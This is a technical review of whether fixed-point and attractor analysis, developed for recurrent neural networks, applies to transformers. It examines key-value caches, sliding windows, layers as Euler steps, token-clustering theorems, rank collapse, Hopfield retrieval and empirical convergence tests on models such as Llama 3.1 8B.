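In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 networks on each of three tasks. One task was to compare the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks held the size of the first pulse in slow points, while others held it in limit cycles, closed loops that the state keeps circling. Both kinds arose even under identical training settings, and both did well on the training inputs. With larger pulses and longer delays, the output of a network with limit cycles began to oscillate.

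An earlier survey of thousands of networks had concluded that the dynamics were largely the same across architectures. Turner and colleagues think the disagreement probably comes from their choice of tasks and their use of unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Singh and colleagues studied what affects the amount of variation between networks, using 3,400 networks and four tasks (*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2024). When they made a task harder, independently trained networks had more similar dynamics but less similar weights. Larger networks varied less in both respects.

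Qian and Pehlevan deliberately produced different solutions. They first trained 40 networks in the usual way on the context task, and all 40 learned the two line attractors. They then trained more networks with a penalty for activity that linearly predicted a standard network's activity. These networks also solved the task, but they used oscillations and did not store the total in slow points. Ordinary training thus tends to produce line attractors on this task, but the task does not require them.

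This objection applies to concluding from one network how others, or a brain, must perform the same task. It does not apply to fixed-point analysis of a particular network, because the analyst examines that network itself. The objection partly applies to the sentiment study. Its results agree across architectures and datasets, but it analysed only the best network for each combination, so it cannot show how much repeated training runs would differ. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* also found different internal structures for the same task and recommends checking results across several independent runs.

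### Text does not provide a constant input

The sentiment networks' fixed points exist under a constant zero input, which the networks never receive while reading a review. The analyst uses this condition to find out what the network retains between informative words, then adds each word's effect back through B. This is justified to the extent that the result describes the network as it reads real text. The evidence is good for the running total, since on test reviews the states stayed close to the fixed points and the linear model's single-step error was small.

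The method works less well when words interact. In a linear model around a fixed point, the effects of separate words add up, so "good" contributes the same amount whether or not "not" comes before it. To explain negation, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had to calculate B, the matrix that determines how each word changes the state, at the state just after "not", which is not a fixed point. They could still describe the change in B with three terms, each proportional to the state's displacement from the line attractor in one direction, which together captured 98% of the variation across modifier words.

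Sentiment classification suits this method because a network can do most of the task by adding up the contributions of separate words. Aitken and colleagues note that this kind of integration alone cannot solve language modelling or translation, although they think it may be part of how recurrent networks do so.

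## Choosing the state and the repeated step in a transformer

Before searching a transformer for fixed points, an analyst has to decide which numbers make up the state and what counts as one step. The state must be complete, so that together with the input it determines what happens next. Four more conditions have to hold:

- The state space stays the same, so that a state can equal its own successor.
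- The system applies one map repeatedly. If the map changes, the next map may move a point that the last one left unchanged, and powers of a single Jacobian no longer predict what happens to a disturbance.
- The analyst can hold the input constant. Otherwise a change in the state may only reflect a change in the input.
- The system takes enough steps for its long-run behaviour to matter. After 32 steps, a disturbance with an eigenvalue of 0.99 still has 72% of its size, and one with an eigenvalue of 1.01 has grown to 137%. The first is stable and the second unstable, but over so few steps the difference is modest.

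The table applies these conditions to five candidates. Two of them need a modified design, either a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers several times, or linear attention, which omits the softmax and can summarise all earlier tokens in a constant-size memory.

| Candidate state | Same state space? | One map? | Constant input? | Steps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, over layers | Yes | No, each layer has its own weights | Yes, the text is fixed during a pass | One per layer | Fails as it stands |
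| Key-value cache, over tokens | No, it grows | Same weights at every token | Yes, by repeating a token | One per token | The whole cache has no fixed point |
| Generated text | No, it grows | Same model and sampling rule | No outside input needed | One per token | Only a summary of fixed size can settle |
| Residual stream, over repeats of a reused block | Yes | Yes | Yes | As many as the user runs | Suitable, but convergence needs testing |
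| Memory of linear attention | Yes | Yes, for a constant input | Yes, by repeating a token | One per token | Suitable, and closest to a recurrent network |

When the repeated step is a layer, the complete state is the residual stream at every position, because attention makes each position's next vector depend on the others. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gives the number of layers as 6 to about 100, and concludes that long-run concepts such as attractors need finite-time replacements when applied across layers. He also points out that generated text never returns to an earlier state, since each new token makes it longer. A model that repeats one sentence forever loops only in the sense that its most recent tokens recur.

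### The key-value cache as a growing state

The key-value cache looks at first like a good counterpart to a recurrent network's state. Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, write the processing of one token as

(hₜ, oₜ) = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where hₜ is the cache after token t, xₜ is the token the model has just read, and oₜ is the final-layer vector from which it computes the next-token probabilities. This is the form of a recurrent update, and the weights inside f are the same at every token. The cache is also complete: given the next token, the model needs nothing else from the past.

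Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, make the comparison exact. They define a multi-state RNN as a recurrent network whose state in each layer is a matrix with g(t) rows after t tokens. If g(t) = 1, this is an ordinary recurrent network. If g(t) = t, it has one row per token, and a transformer fits the definition with the update

Kₜ = (Kₜ₋₁; kₜ) and Vₜ = (Vₜ₋₁; vₜ)

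where the semicolon adds the new key or value as a row below the old ones. It is therefore correct to call a transformer a recurrent network with a growing state, but the growth violates the first condition. In LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, the cache takes up 0.15 gigabytes at 256 tokens and 2.18 gigabytes at 4,096. The update turns a cache of t rows into one of t + 1 rows, so no cache can equal its own successor.

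Giving the cache infinitely many rows, all empty at the start, would put every cache in the same space. The state would still change at every step, because each token fills an empty row.

A standard causal model also never revises an entry. If a story introduces a man as a doctor and later reveals that he is an impostor, the model can record the correction only in the entries of later tokens. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains how this limits a model that has to update a quantity repeatedly, sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ). Each new value depends on the previous one, and information within a pass only flows upwards, so the model has to compute each value in a higher layer than the last until it runs out of layers.

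This limit does not apply to every running quantity. Mozer and colleagues note that for some update rules, a layer can compute the final value directly from all the inputs, without computing the intermediate values. Addition is one such rule, so a transformer can count positive and negative words without passing a total from word to word.

The whole cache cannot settle, but a quantity computed from it can. For example, if the text repeats a phrase, the newest entries may become increasingly similar. These entries are not a complete state, though, because the model also attends to older ones. They can therefore appear to reach a fixed point and then start changing again, even though the input has not changed.

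Some designs do revise earlier cache entries. Oomerjee and colleagues added a second, smaller transformer that runs whenever the model finishes a line of reasoning. It rewrites the entries for that line and the earlier entries that the line attended to most. This raised accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by up to 6.6 percentage points. Since rewriting does not change the size of the cache, one could look for caches that it leaves unchanged. In normal use, however, the model adds new tokens between rewrites, so it never applies the rewriting map repeatedly to the same cache. Mozer and colleagues describe a more thoroughly recurrent design, in which earlier positions keep sending signals from their deep layers back to their shallow ones as new tokens arrive. They suggest that this design may have attractor dynamics because every layer continues to update.

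### Sliding windows and eviction

Fixing the number of cache entries at k gives the cache a constant size. The simplest way to do this is with a sliding window, in which each new token's entry replaces the oldest one once the window is full. If the model encodes only the relative positions of tokens, the update is then a single map, and the conditions for fixed-point analysis hold.

The resulting fixed points provide little information about memory. Suppose a model with a sliding window of k tokens receives the same token repeatedly. First-layer keys and values depend only on the token itself, so all those in the cache are identical after k repetitions. Each higher layer takes another k − 1 repetitions, because each of its entries depends on a window of entries in the layer below. With L layers, the whole cache is constant after L(k − 1) + 1 repetitions. For 32 layers and a window of 4,096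 tokens, the cache retains nothing of the earlier text after 131,041 repetitions.

A window of three numbers shows what the linear model looks like. The update (a, b, c) → (b, c, x) has the Jacobian

J = [0 1 0; 0 0 1; 0 0 0]

All eigenvalues of J are 0, and J³ = 0. The formula for the time constant therefore gives zero steps, yet the window holds each input at full strength until that input drops out. J is an extreme case of a non-normal matrix. The Jacobian of the full sliding-window cache at its fixed point is another, since its eigenvalues are also all 0.

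Removing the earliest tokens from an ordinary model's cache harms its predictions, and Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which keeping just the first one to four of them helped greatly. These permanent entries have eigenvalues of exactly 1 only because the update copies them unchanged. New tokens cannot change them, so they cannot hold a running total as a line attractor does.

Oren and colleagues propose a more flexible rule, TOVA, which drops the entry that currently receives the least attention. With an eighth of the full 4,096-token cache, three models of about 7 billion parameters each predicted the text of novels almost as well as they did with the full cache, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) within 0.4 points. For questions about scientific papers, the models needed half the cache to come within one point of the full model's score. Between 73% and 76% of the entries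 TOVA kept were recent, and it kept the first token until the end.

Oren and colleagues conclude from these results that transformers often behave in practice like recurrent networks with a bounded state. This conclusion concerns how much of the cache a model needs and does not establish whether the cache settles. The eviction rule also complicates any search for fixed points. A slight change in the attention scores can change which entry the rule drops, so the update map has jumps, where it has no Jacobian. Even if a search succeeds, its result applies to the model with eviction and may not hold for the full model on tasks that depend on distant details.

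### A running average without an attractor

The sentiment networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues added up positive and negative words along a line attractor. An attention head can do nearly the same with no attractor at all. Suppose that a head's stored value is +1 for a positive word, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a neutral one, and that it attends equally to every word so far. Its output is then the mean of the values:

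| Word number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the word | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Total on a line attractor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean from the attention head | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.2 |

The mean and the total always have the same sign, so a classifier that uses only the sign gives the same answer with either. The head's outputs over many reviews would also spread along a line from negative to positive, much like the recurrent networks' states.

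The mean after T words can be written recursively:

m_T = ((T − 1)/T) m_(T−1) + v_T/T

where v_T is the value of word T. This resembles a recurrent update, but the multiplier (T − 1)/T is different at every step, so the system is not autonomous. Treating it as autonomous gives wrong predictions. At T = 1,000 the multiplier is 0.999. If it stayed the same, about 0.0001 of a disturbance to the mean would remain after 9,000 more words. With the true multipliers a tenth remains, because their product is 1,000/10,000.

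At each word, the head averages all the stored values afresh instead of computing its output from the previous mean. The first word's weight in the average is 1/T, so it falls from 1 to 0.2 over the five words. The first word still affects the output because its value is in the cache, not because of an eigenvalue near 1.

An experimenter can distinguish the two mechanisms by intervening. If 0.5 is added to the head's output at the third word, its output at the fourth is still (1 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0. Later layers may carry the disturbance forward, but this head does not. On a line attractor, a push of 0.5 along the line at the third word would still be there at the fourth. Changing one of the head's stored values does affect its later outputs, since adding 0.5 to v₁ shifts every later mean by 0.5/T.

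Most heads attend to some tokens more than others, and their queries change from token to token. The head then gives new weights to all the old values, so the previous average is no longer enough to compute the next one. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Sieber and colleagues that causal attention can still be written exactly as a linear recurrence. Its matrices depend on the queries, the keys and the normalisation, so in general they change over the sequence, as the multiplier does in the running mean. Writing attention as a recurrence therefore does not by itself make it suitable for fixed-point analysis.

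### Transformers and recurrent networks on the same tasks

Heidenreich, Vlachas and Koumoutsakos (2024), in *Deconstructing Recurrence, Attention, and Gating*, describe recurrent networks and transformers with one equation. Each model takes the current observation and a history H, and returns a prediction and an updated history. In a recurrent network, H is a vector whose update the network learns. In their transformers, H is a list of recent observations, updated by adding the newest and dropping the oldest. They compared the models mainly on forecasting chaotic systems. Adding attention improved the recurrent networks on most tasks, but adding a recurrent memory to the transformers made them worse.

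Forecasting accuracy does not show how a model uses its history. *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* (Aitken, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examines the inner workings of networks that convert one sequence into another. One was a recurrent network with attention. Another used only attention, with its recurrent connections removed and a vector for each position added to its inputs. In a simple task, the networks replaced each letter with its place in the alphabet, so that B, A, C became 2, 1, 3.

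The researchers split each internal vector into the average for its position, the average contribution of its word, and a remainder. In both networks, the position averages for input and output followed matching curves, which led the network to attend to the right letter at each step. Recurrent dynamics produced these curves in the recurrent network, but position vectors produced them in the attention-only network, which has no dynamics from one step to the next. A smooth path through state space is therefore weak evidence of recurrent dynamics.

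The two networks also handled context differently. In a second task, "run twice" had to become "RUN RUN", and both networks got at least 98% of words right. When the recurrent network reached "twice", its state depended on the verb before it, so it processed "run twice" almost as if it were "run run". The attention-only network represented "twice" the same way whatever came before. At the output stage, this representation reduced attention to "twice", and the network attended to the preceding verb instead. This network had no self-attention, so information could not pass between its input words. A full transformer could copy the verb into the entry for "twice", and its solution might lie between the two.

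Duthé and colleagues studied attention in single-layer transformers that predict physical systems. In one experiment, a head without the usual residual connection had to predict the next position of a vibrating mass from its last two positions. The exact rule is a sum of those two positions, each multiplied by a coefficient. Softmax weights are never negative, so a single head can only give the two positions coefficients of the same sign. The head succeeded for a stiff spring, whose coefficients were −0.44 and −0.98, and failed for a softer one, which needed one positive and one negative coefficient. Two heads together could represent the softer spring. The failure was therefore a limit of a single head without a residual connection, and is weak evidence about full-sized transformers.

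They also used the Van der Pol oscillator, a system that settles into a repeating cycle. Predicting its motion requires both position and velocity, but the models saw only position. A network given a single position did poorly, while a transformer given the last five did much better because successive positions show which way the oscillator is moving. Without position encodings, the transformer's attention became almost uniform, so the trained head computed approximately the kind of average described above.

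The transformer's internal vector traced a closed loop as it followed the oscillator, but this does not show that the transformer has a limit cycle of its own. The researchers trained it to predict one step ahead from observed positions that already follow a cycle, so any internal vector that tracks those positions will also loop. To find out whether the model itself has an attractor, one would have to feed its predictions back as inputs, start it from many windows of five positions, and see where it ends up. With this feedback, the system would satisfy the conditions for fixed-point analysis, because the window has a constant size and the model applies the same map to it at each step.

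## When layers can be treated as time steps

Each transformer layer has its own weights, so the residual stream is not a state that the same function updates repeatedly. Researchers still often treat depth as time, and they have proved theorems about where token vectors go as the number of layers grows. These theorems hold for simplified models, so their relevance to a real transformer depends on which of their assumptions it meets.

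### The Euler step

A differential equation dx/ds = φ(x, s) gives the velocity of a state x at every time s. The Euler method solves it approximately by moving the state a short way at its current velocity, then recalculating the velocity. With N steps in one unit of time, each step is

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (1/N) φ(xₙ, n/N)

A residual layer has a similar form:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream at all positions and fₗ is everything that layer l adds to it. The two equations match if fₗ(h) = φ(h, l/N)/N. Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced the neural ODE, a differential equation in which a neural network gives the velocity, and Lu and colleagues (2019) extended this idea to transformers.

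The analogy depends on what the layers do. The matching form alone is not evidence for it, because any map g(h) can be written as h + (g(h) − h).

Layers can be treated as time steps only if the steps are small. The solutions of dx/ds = −x decay to 0, and an Euler step of size η multiplies x by 1 − η. Ten steps of size 0.1 leave 0.349 of the starting value, close to the exact 0.368. A step of size 2.5 multiplies x by −1.5, so the state grows and changes sign each time. Zero is a fixed point in both cases, but it is unstable with the large steps.

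The layer functions also have to vary smoothly with depth, so that one function φ(x, s) can describe them all. Fixed points further require that φ not depend on s. In the equation dx/ds = s − x, the velocity at time s is zero at x = s, but this point moves as time passes, so no state stays at rest. A network can therefore approximate a differential equation very well and still have no fixed points.

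### When a residual network approximates a differential equation

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, calculated how far apart the network and the equation can be. They gave each layer a step of size 1/N and joined the layer functions into one smooth φ. If φ changes with x at a rate of at most L, then after n layers

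‖xₙ − x(n/N)‖ ≤ C_N (e^L − 1)/(2NL)

where C_N is the greatest acceleration in the region that contains the solution. The error vanishes in very deep networks if C_N stays bounded, but C_N can grow as fast as N.

Two of their examples show how this happens. In one, the function at layer n always returns the number n. The network adds (N − 1)/2 in total and the differential equation adds N/2, so they differ by 1/2 at any depth. In the other, each layer has a single weight, alternately +1 and −1, and its function returns the square of that weight. The network adds 1 in total. If the analyst builds φ by interpolating the weights, the interpolated weight passes through zero between layers and the equation adds only 1/3. Interpolating the layers' outputs instead would give the correct total of 1, so the error also depends on which equation the analyst chooses.

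Sander and colleagues also proved that some networks with linear layer functions converge to a neural ODE as the depth N grows. The proof assumes that the initial loss and weights are small, and that the weights of neighbouring layers initially differ by an amount of order 1/N. Gradient descent then keeps neighbouring layers this similar throughout training. They left nonlinear layers, and therefore transformers, to future work.

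Their experiments included a 300-layer network in which the paths of different inputs crossed, which is impossible for solutions of a one-dimensional differential equation. They also tried to train part of a 101-layer image classifier by reconstructing each block's input from its output, as if running a differential equation backwards. The reconstruction error falls as 1/N, where N is the number of blocks. Training failed with the 23 blocks in that part of the network, and Llama 3.1 8B has not many more, with 32 layers.

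### Tokens as interacting particles

*The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the same attention layer acted on a text for an unlimited time, the tokens would gather around limiting objects. The initial tokens determine the locations of these objects, and the eigenvalues of the value matrix determine their type.

The argument is easiest to follow in a simplified model from Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues' *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023). Each token's vector is a particle, and the state consists of the positions of all n particles. Normalisation keeps every vector at length 1, so the particles move on a sphere in d-dimensional space. The query, key and value matrices all equal the identity matrix, at every depth. The velocity of particle i is

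dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ( Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ) )

The expression in brackets is the output of attention, which here is an average of the tokens that gives more weight to those similar to xᵢ. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly similarity affects the weights. At β = 0 all tokens have equal weight, and at large β each token attends almost only to itself and its closest neighbours. Pᵢ removes the component of this average along xᵢ, which keeps xᵢ on the sphere.

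Each particle thus moves towards the others, especially those already near it. To find out where this ends, the researchers use an energy:

E = (1/2β) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ)

E is highest when all tokens coincide, and it increases along every path until the tokens stop. The tokens must therefore approach an arrangement in which E no longer changes. From almost every starting arrangement, this is a local maximum rather than a saddle. Earlier work had proved that in three or more dimensions, with any number of tokens and any β, the only local maxima are those where all tokens coincide. In these cases, the tokens therefore converge to a single point from almost every start.

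If d is at least n and the particles start at random positions, they approach this point exponentially fast. This part of the result also holds for other query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is the identity.

The system is at a fixed point whenever all tokens are at the same point on the sphere, wherever that point is. The attractor is therefore a continuous set of fixed points, as in a line attractor, and the initial tokens determine where on it the system ends up.

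### Several clusters before one

The final collapse can take far longer than a real network has layers. Suppose 32 tokens start at right angles to each other. By symmetry, the cosine of the angle between any two of them is always the same. It starts at 0 and, according to the equation that Geshkovski and colleagues derive, initially rises at a rate of

2/(e^β + 31)

If each layer is a step of size 0.1, then 32 layers cover 3.2 units of time. With β = 1, the cosine similarity between tokens reaches about 0.94 by then, so they have almost merged. With β = 9, the similarity is still below 0.001.

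When some tokens start closer together than others, the tokens may first form several clusters. In simulations on a circle, they settled into two clusters at β = 4 and three at β = 9, and stayed there for some time. Such a long-lived but temporary arrangement is called metastable. Geshkovski and colleagues posed the existence of metastable states at large β as an open problem. Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, cite another study in which tokens stayed near several clusters for an exponentially long time. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, also includes long metastable states in a general description of these models.

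Metastable clusters are slow regions, not attractors, because the tokens eventually leave them. A network with a few dozen layers could therefore end with its tokens in clear clusters without having reached an attractor. However, this depends on details of the model. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) studies tokens that do not attend to themselves, in the limit where the numbers of tokens and dimensions grow together. In that model, arrangements with several clusters can be true fixed points.

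Geshkovski and colleagues also looked at ALBERT XLarge v2, a trained language model that uses the same weights in all 24 layers. On one randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraph, the number of token pairs whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction grew in the later layers, and it grew further when they ran the model for 48 layers. The result agrees with the theory, but it comes from a single text and a model that meets the assumption of shared weights.

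### What the clustering proofs leave out

The proofs assume a single attention head and do not cover MLPs, which Geshkovski and colleagues consider beyond their current methods. An MLP gives identical outputs for identical tokens, so it cannot separate tokens that have fully merged. But it can move two similar tokens apart, possibly faster than attention brings them together.

In the model above, every token attends to every other because there is no causal mask. With a mask and identity matrices, the first token attends only to itself and never moves, while each later token moves towards those before it. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that tokens also cluster with a mask, under weaker assumptions than in the unmasked case. In its simulations, the tokens seldom reached a single cluster and remained in several for a very long time.

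Weights that change with depth are harder to analyze. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) studies a one-dimensional model in which attention to the first token changes over time. It compares a token to a small ball on a moving hill and proves that at most one path fails to converge to +1 or −1. Convergence is therefore possible even when the update map changes. However, the result requires the changes to satisfy regularity conditions, and nobody has shown that the separately trained layers of a large transformer meet them.

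### Rank collapse in pure attention

An earlier theorem allows different weights in every layer. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied networks made only of attention, without MLPs or skip connections (the additions that build up the residual stream). They proved that if the weights and the initial differences between tokens are small enough, all token vectors become identical as depth increases. This is called rank collapse because the matrix of token vectors then has rank 1.

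Let r be the size of the differences between tokens. The bound they proved is equivalent to

rₗ₊₁ ≤ c rₗ³

where c increases with the size of the weights and the number of heads. The cube has a simple explanation. Tokens get different outputs only to the extent that they have different attention weights, and these differences are of order r². Attention then applies the weights to vectors that themselves differ by r, which contributes the third factor. If c = 1 and r = 0.1, the differences are at most 0.001 after one layer and 10⁻⁹ after two. In experiments on three models, with the other components removed, the differences also shrank rapidly, both before and after training.

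The theorem doesn't require shared weights, because identical tokens remain identical after an attention layer whatever its weights. The vector they share may still change at every layer. Rank collapse is therefore convergence to the set of states where all tokens are identical, but not necessarily to a fixed point in that set.

The Euler argument does not apply to these networks, since it requires the skip connection. Dong and colleagues showed that with skip connections, the differences never shrink for infinitely many choices of weights. The simplest is to set all value weights to zero, so that the layers add nothing. This result does not establish that trained transformers avoid collapse. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites a later result that skip connections prevent collapse only when the weights are large. This is consistent with the clustering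 theorems, in which tokens merge despite a skip connection.

MLPs can slow the collapse. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) cites a proof that layer normalisation can prevent or reduce it, contrary to Dong and colleagues' earlier view that layer normalisation made no difference. For some value matrices, however, attention with layer normalisation still collapses exponentially.

### When tokens approach or separate

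Pham and colleagues derived conditions under which tokens move together or apart. Their model has attention, a skip connection and constant weights, but no MLP or normalisation, so vectors can change length. Let W be the matrix that produces the attention scores, V the value matrix, and A = W(Vᵀ)⁻¹. They proved the following for symmetric A, with distances measured in a way that depends on A:

- If A is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive), the distances between tokens never decrease.
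- If A is negative definite, the distances never increase. If W is also positive definite, all tokens converge to zero.

With a single token and one dimension, the equation is dx/dt = Vx. The token shrinks to zero if V = −1 and grows without limit if V = 2.

Normalisation can reverse the conclusion. When W and V are both the identity, so is A, and the distances never decrease. But with normalisation, which keeps the tokens on a sphere, the same matrices bring almost every set of tokens together at one point. Rigollet adds that the common normalisation schemes differ in how fast tokens come together. Anyone who claims that tokens converge should therefore specify whether they mean the tokens' positions or only their directions.

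To test the theory, Pham and colleagues trained 24-layer models whose matrices had to meet its conditions. After they removed the MLPs and normalisation, the token vectors shrank or grew in length as predicted. In a complete model, tokens in the deeper layers formed groups that moved in similar directions. The evidence for the predictions about length therefore comes only from a model altered to fit the theory.

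### Attention as one step of memory retrieval

The analogy with Hopfield's associative memory concerns what happens within a single layer. In Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues' *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), a network stores patterns x₁, …, x_N and updates its state h by

h′ = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(β xᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·h)

This update is the attention formula, with h as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeating it brings an energy function to a stationary value and that the steps shrink to zero.

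With stored patterns +1 and −1 and β = 2, the update is h′ = tanh(2h), which is the one-unit network used earlier. At h = 0.3, the weights are 0.77 on +1 and 0.23 on −1, so the next state is 0.54. Further updates give 0.79 and 0.92, and the state approaches the fixed point at about 0.9575.

A transformer layer takes only the first of these steps. The next layer has different weights, and different patterns because the other tokens have also changed. If a skip connection adds the layer's output to the state, the update becomes h′ = h + tanh(2h), and repeating it from 0.3 gives 0.84, 1.77 and 2.77. The fixed points at ±0.9575 are gone, leaving only the unstable one at 0. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) notes that the exact match with attention also requires a single head and identity projection matrices.

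One step can still be enough to retrieve a pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that when patterns are well separated, the distance from the fixed point after one update is exponentially small in the separation. With β = 10 in the example, the state goes from 0.3 to 0.995 in one update. Attention can therefore act as a memory lookup, but this does not imply that the stack of layers converges.

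If several patterns are similar, the update can converge to an average of them, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state. This state is a fixed point that nearby states approach and stay at, unlike the metastable clusters described above, which eventually merge.

### What to measure in a given model

To decide whether depth can count as time in a particular transformer, an analyst can record residual streams from many texts and make these measurements:

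- **Step size.** Apply layer l twice and compare fₗ(h + fₗ(h)) with fₗ(h). If the step is small, the two updates are almost equal.
- **Smoothness with depth.** Give two neighbouring layers the same input and compare fₗ₊₁(h) with fₗ(h). In a 32-layer model that follows a smooth differential equation, they should typically differ by a few per cent. A smooth path through the layers is not enough, because unrelated layers also produce one if their updates are small compared with the stream.
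- **A common resting point.** Look for a state at which the updates of all the remaining layers, and not just one, are close to zero.
- **Contraction.** Disturb the stream at one layer and see whether the disturbance shrinks through the later ones. Record changes in length and direction separately.
- **Available depth.** Compare the number of layers that a disturbance needs to die out with the number that remain.

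The first two measurements test whether a differential equation describes the layers. They correspond to the movement of the state and the change in the layer function, the two sources of acceleration in Sander and colleagues' bound. Only the other three measurements can provide evidence for an attractor.

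## Testing for convergence across the layers of a trained transformer

The clustering theorems describe simplified models, so only experiments can show whether states converge over the layers of a trained transformer. The table lists five kinds of test, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a positive result can show | What can produce it without convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the states of successive layers in two dimensions | The states follow a regular path or form groups | Random walks, or the plotting method |
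| Compare the states of different layers | Later layers turn the stream less | Growth in the stream's length |
| Disturb a state and follow it | Nearby states come together | Growth in length, or information from undisturbed tokens |
| Delete, swap or repeat layers | Some layers do similar work | Small updates of any kind |
| Replace several layers with one shared block | One function can reproduce the work of several layers | A flexible block fitted to typical paths |

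An attractor over depth requires that states converge as they pass through the layers and that the layers apply roughly the same map. Perturbing a state tests whether states converge. Swapping layers or replacing them with a shared block only tests whether the layers apply similar maps, so even the last test in the table cannot establish convergence on its own.

### Paths in two dimensions

Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the last token's residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B before every attention step and every MLP, which gave 64 states per text. In two dimensions, these states followed a consistent, curved path, but a random walk would do the same. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed that the first two principal components of a long random walk in many dimensions account for about 61% and 15% of its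 variance. Plotted against each other, these components trace part of a parabola, even though the walk's steps are independent.

Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted the value of each of the stream's 4,096 units against its change from one sublayer to the next. The resulting paths made 10.74 full turns on average, compared with about zero when the order of the layers was random. They likened the paths to unstable periodic orbits. However, a point in such a plot moves right whenever the change is positive and left whenever it is negative, so any fluctuating quantity tends to circle clockwise. A random walk of 64 points with independent Gaussian steps, plotted with the change at each point estimated from its two neighbours, turns by about 64 degrees per step on average. That adds up to about 11 full turns, so the observed count is not evidence of periodic orbits.

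Shuffling the data to break the link between a unit's value and its change removes the rotation regardless of what caused it, so a better control is an artificial path that is as smooth as the real one but has no dynamics of interest.

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports an oscillation that has a similar explanation. As Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters wrote out their reasoning, Anderson recorded the final layer's state at each new token and computed the cosine between each step and the next. The average was about −0.4 for law, science, code and mathematics at both sizes. Anderson suggests that attention and feed-forward layers push in opposite directions. But Anderson compared successive tokens only at the final layer, so the result cannot show what happens from one layer to the next.

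Nor does −0.4 require an oscillation. Independent random points give −0.5, because a step away from the average is usually followed by a step back. If each state instead keeps a fraction ρ of the previous state's deviation from the average and adds independent noise, the expected cosine in many dimensions is approximately

−(1 − ρ)/2

This equals −0.4 when ρ = 0.2. In such a process, deviations die away quickly without ever oscillating.

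### Clusters of prompts about the same concept

Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, propose that a model's layers contract prompts about the same concept towards a set of states specific to that concept. They gave 28 prompts about four fictional worlds to Llama 3.1 8B and plotted the model's states with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors near each other in two dimensions. The prompts about each world formed a cluster, most clearly at layer 24, even though those prompts shared almost no keywords. Programming languages formed clusters at layer 19.

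In most of their experiments, a concept's attractor is the average state of its prompts at the layer that best separates the concepts. One can compute this average for any labelled set of prompts, whether or not an attractor exists. To model the contraction itself, Chytas and Singh fitted a map of the form

h′ = Mh + t

separately to each concept, and chose the number of repetitions that best carried the states from layer 0 to the later layer. They required M to shrink all distances. Every map of this kind has exactly one fixed point, to which all states converge, so the fit assumes the attractor that it is supposed to reveal.

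The fit is also very flexible, since M has nearly 17 million entries for vectors of 4,096 numbers. Setting M to zero and t to the cluster's average would send every prompt to that average in one step. The fit also needs a new map for each concept, whereas the model uses the same layers for all of them.

A simpler explanation of the clusters is that the states encode what a prompt is about. If the clusters were attractors, the states would also have to stay in them through later layers. Chytas and Singh select layer 24 because it has the greatest separation, so the concepts are less well separated in the several layers that follow.

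Their interventions show that the averages are useful. Subtracting the average state for toxic text from every token's state at layer 16 reduced a toxicity score from 71.60 to 37.66. It also lowered ROUGE, which measures overlap with reference text, from 73.15 to 61.27. But subtracting a direction that represents toxicity should have this effect even if nothing attracts states towards the toxic average. A more direct test would start a state halfway between two concepts' averages and check whether later layers move it to one of them.

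### Growth that looks like convergence

The residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth, which can make states appear to converge when only their directions are compared. Suppose a disturbance of length 1 enters at right angles to a stream vector of length 1, and later layers make the stream vector ten times as long but leave the disturbance unchanged. The angle between the disturbed and undisturbed streams falls from 45 degrees to about 6, and their cosine similarity rises from 0.71 to 0.995, but the distance between them is still 1.

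Growth also makes neighbouring layers look increasingly alike. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones, the stream never settles. Yet the cosine similarity between its states after layers l and l + 1 is

√(l/(l + 1))

which rises from 0.71 at the start to 0.98 by the last of 32 layers. Fernando and Guitchounts found that cosine similarity between successive states increased with depth in Llama, but the distance between them increased too, especially in the last third of the model. If the stream were coming to rest, the steps would get shorter.

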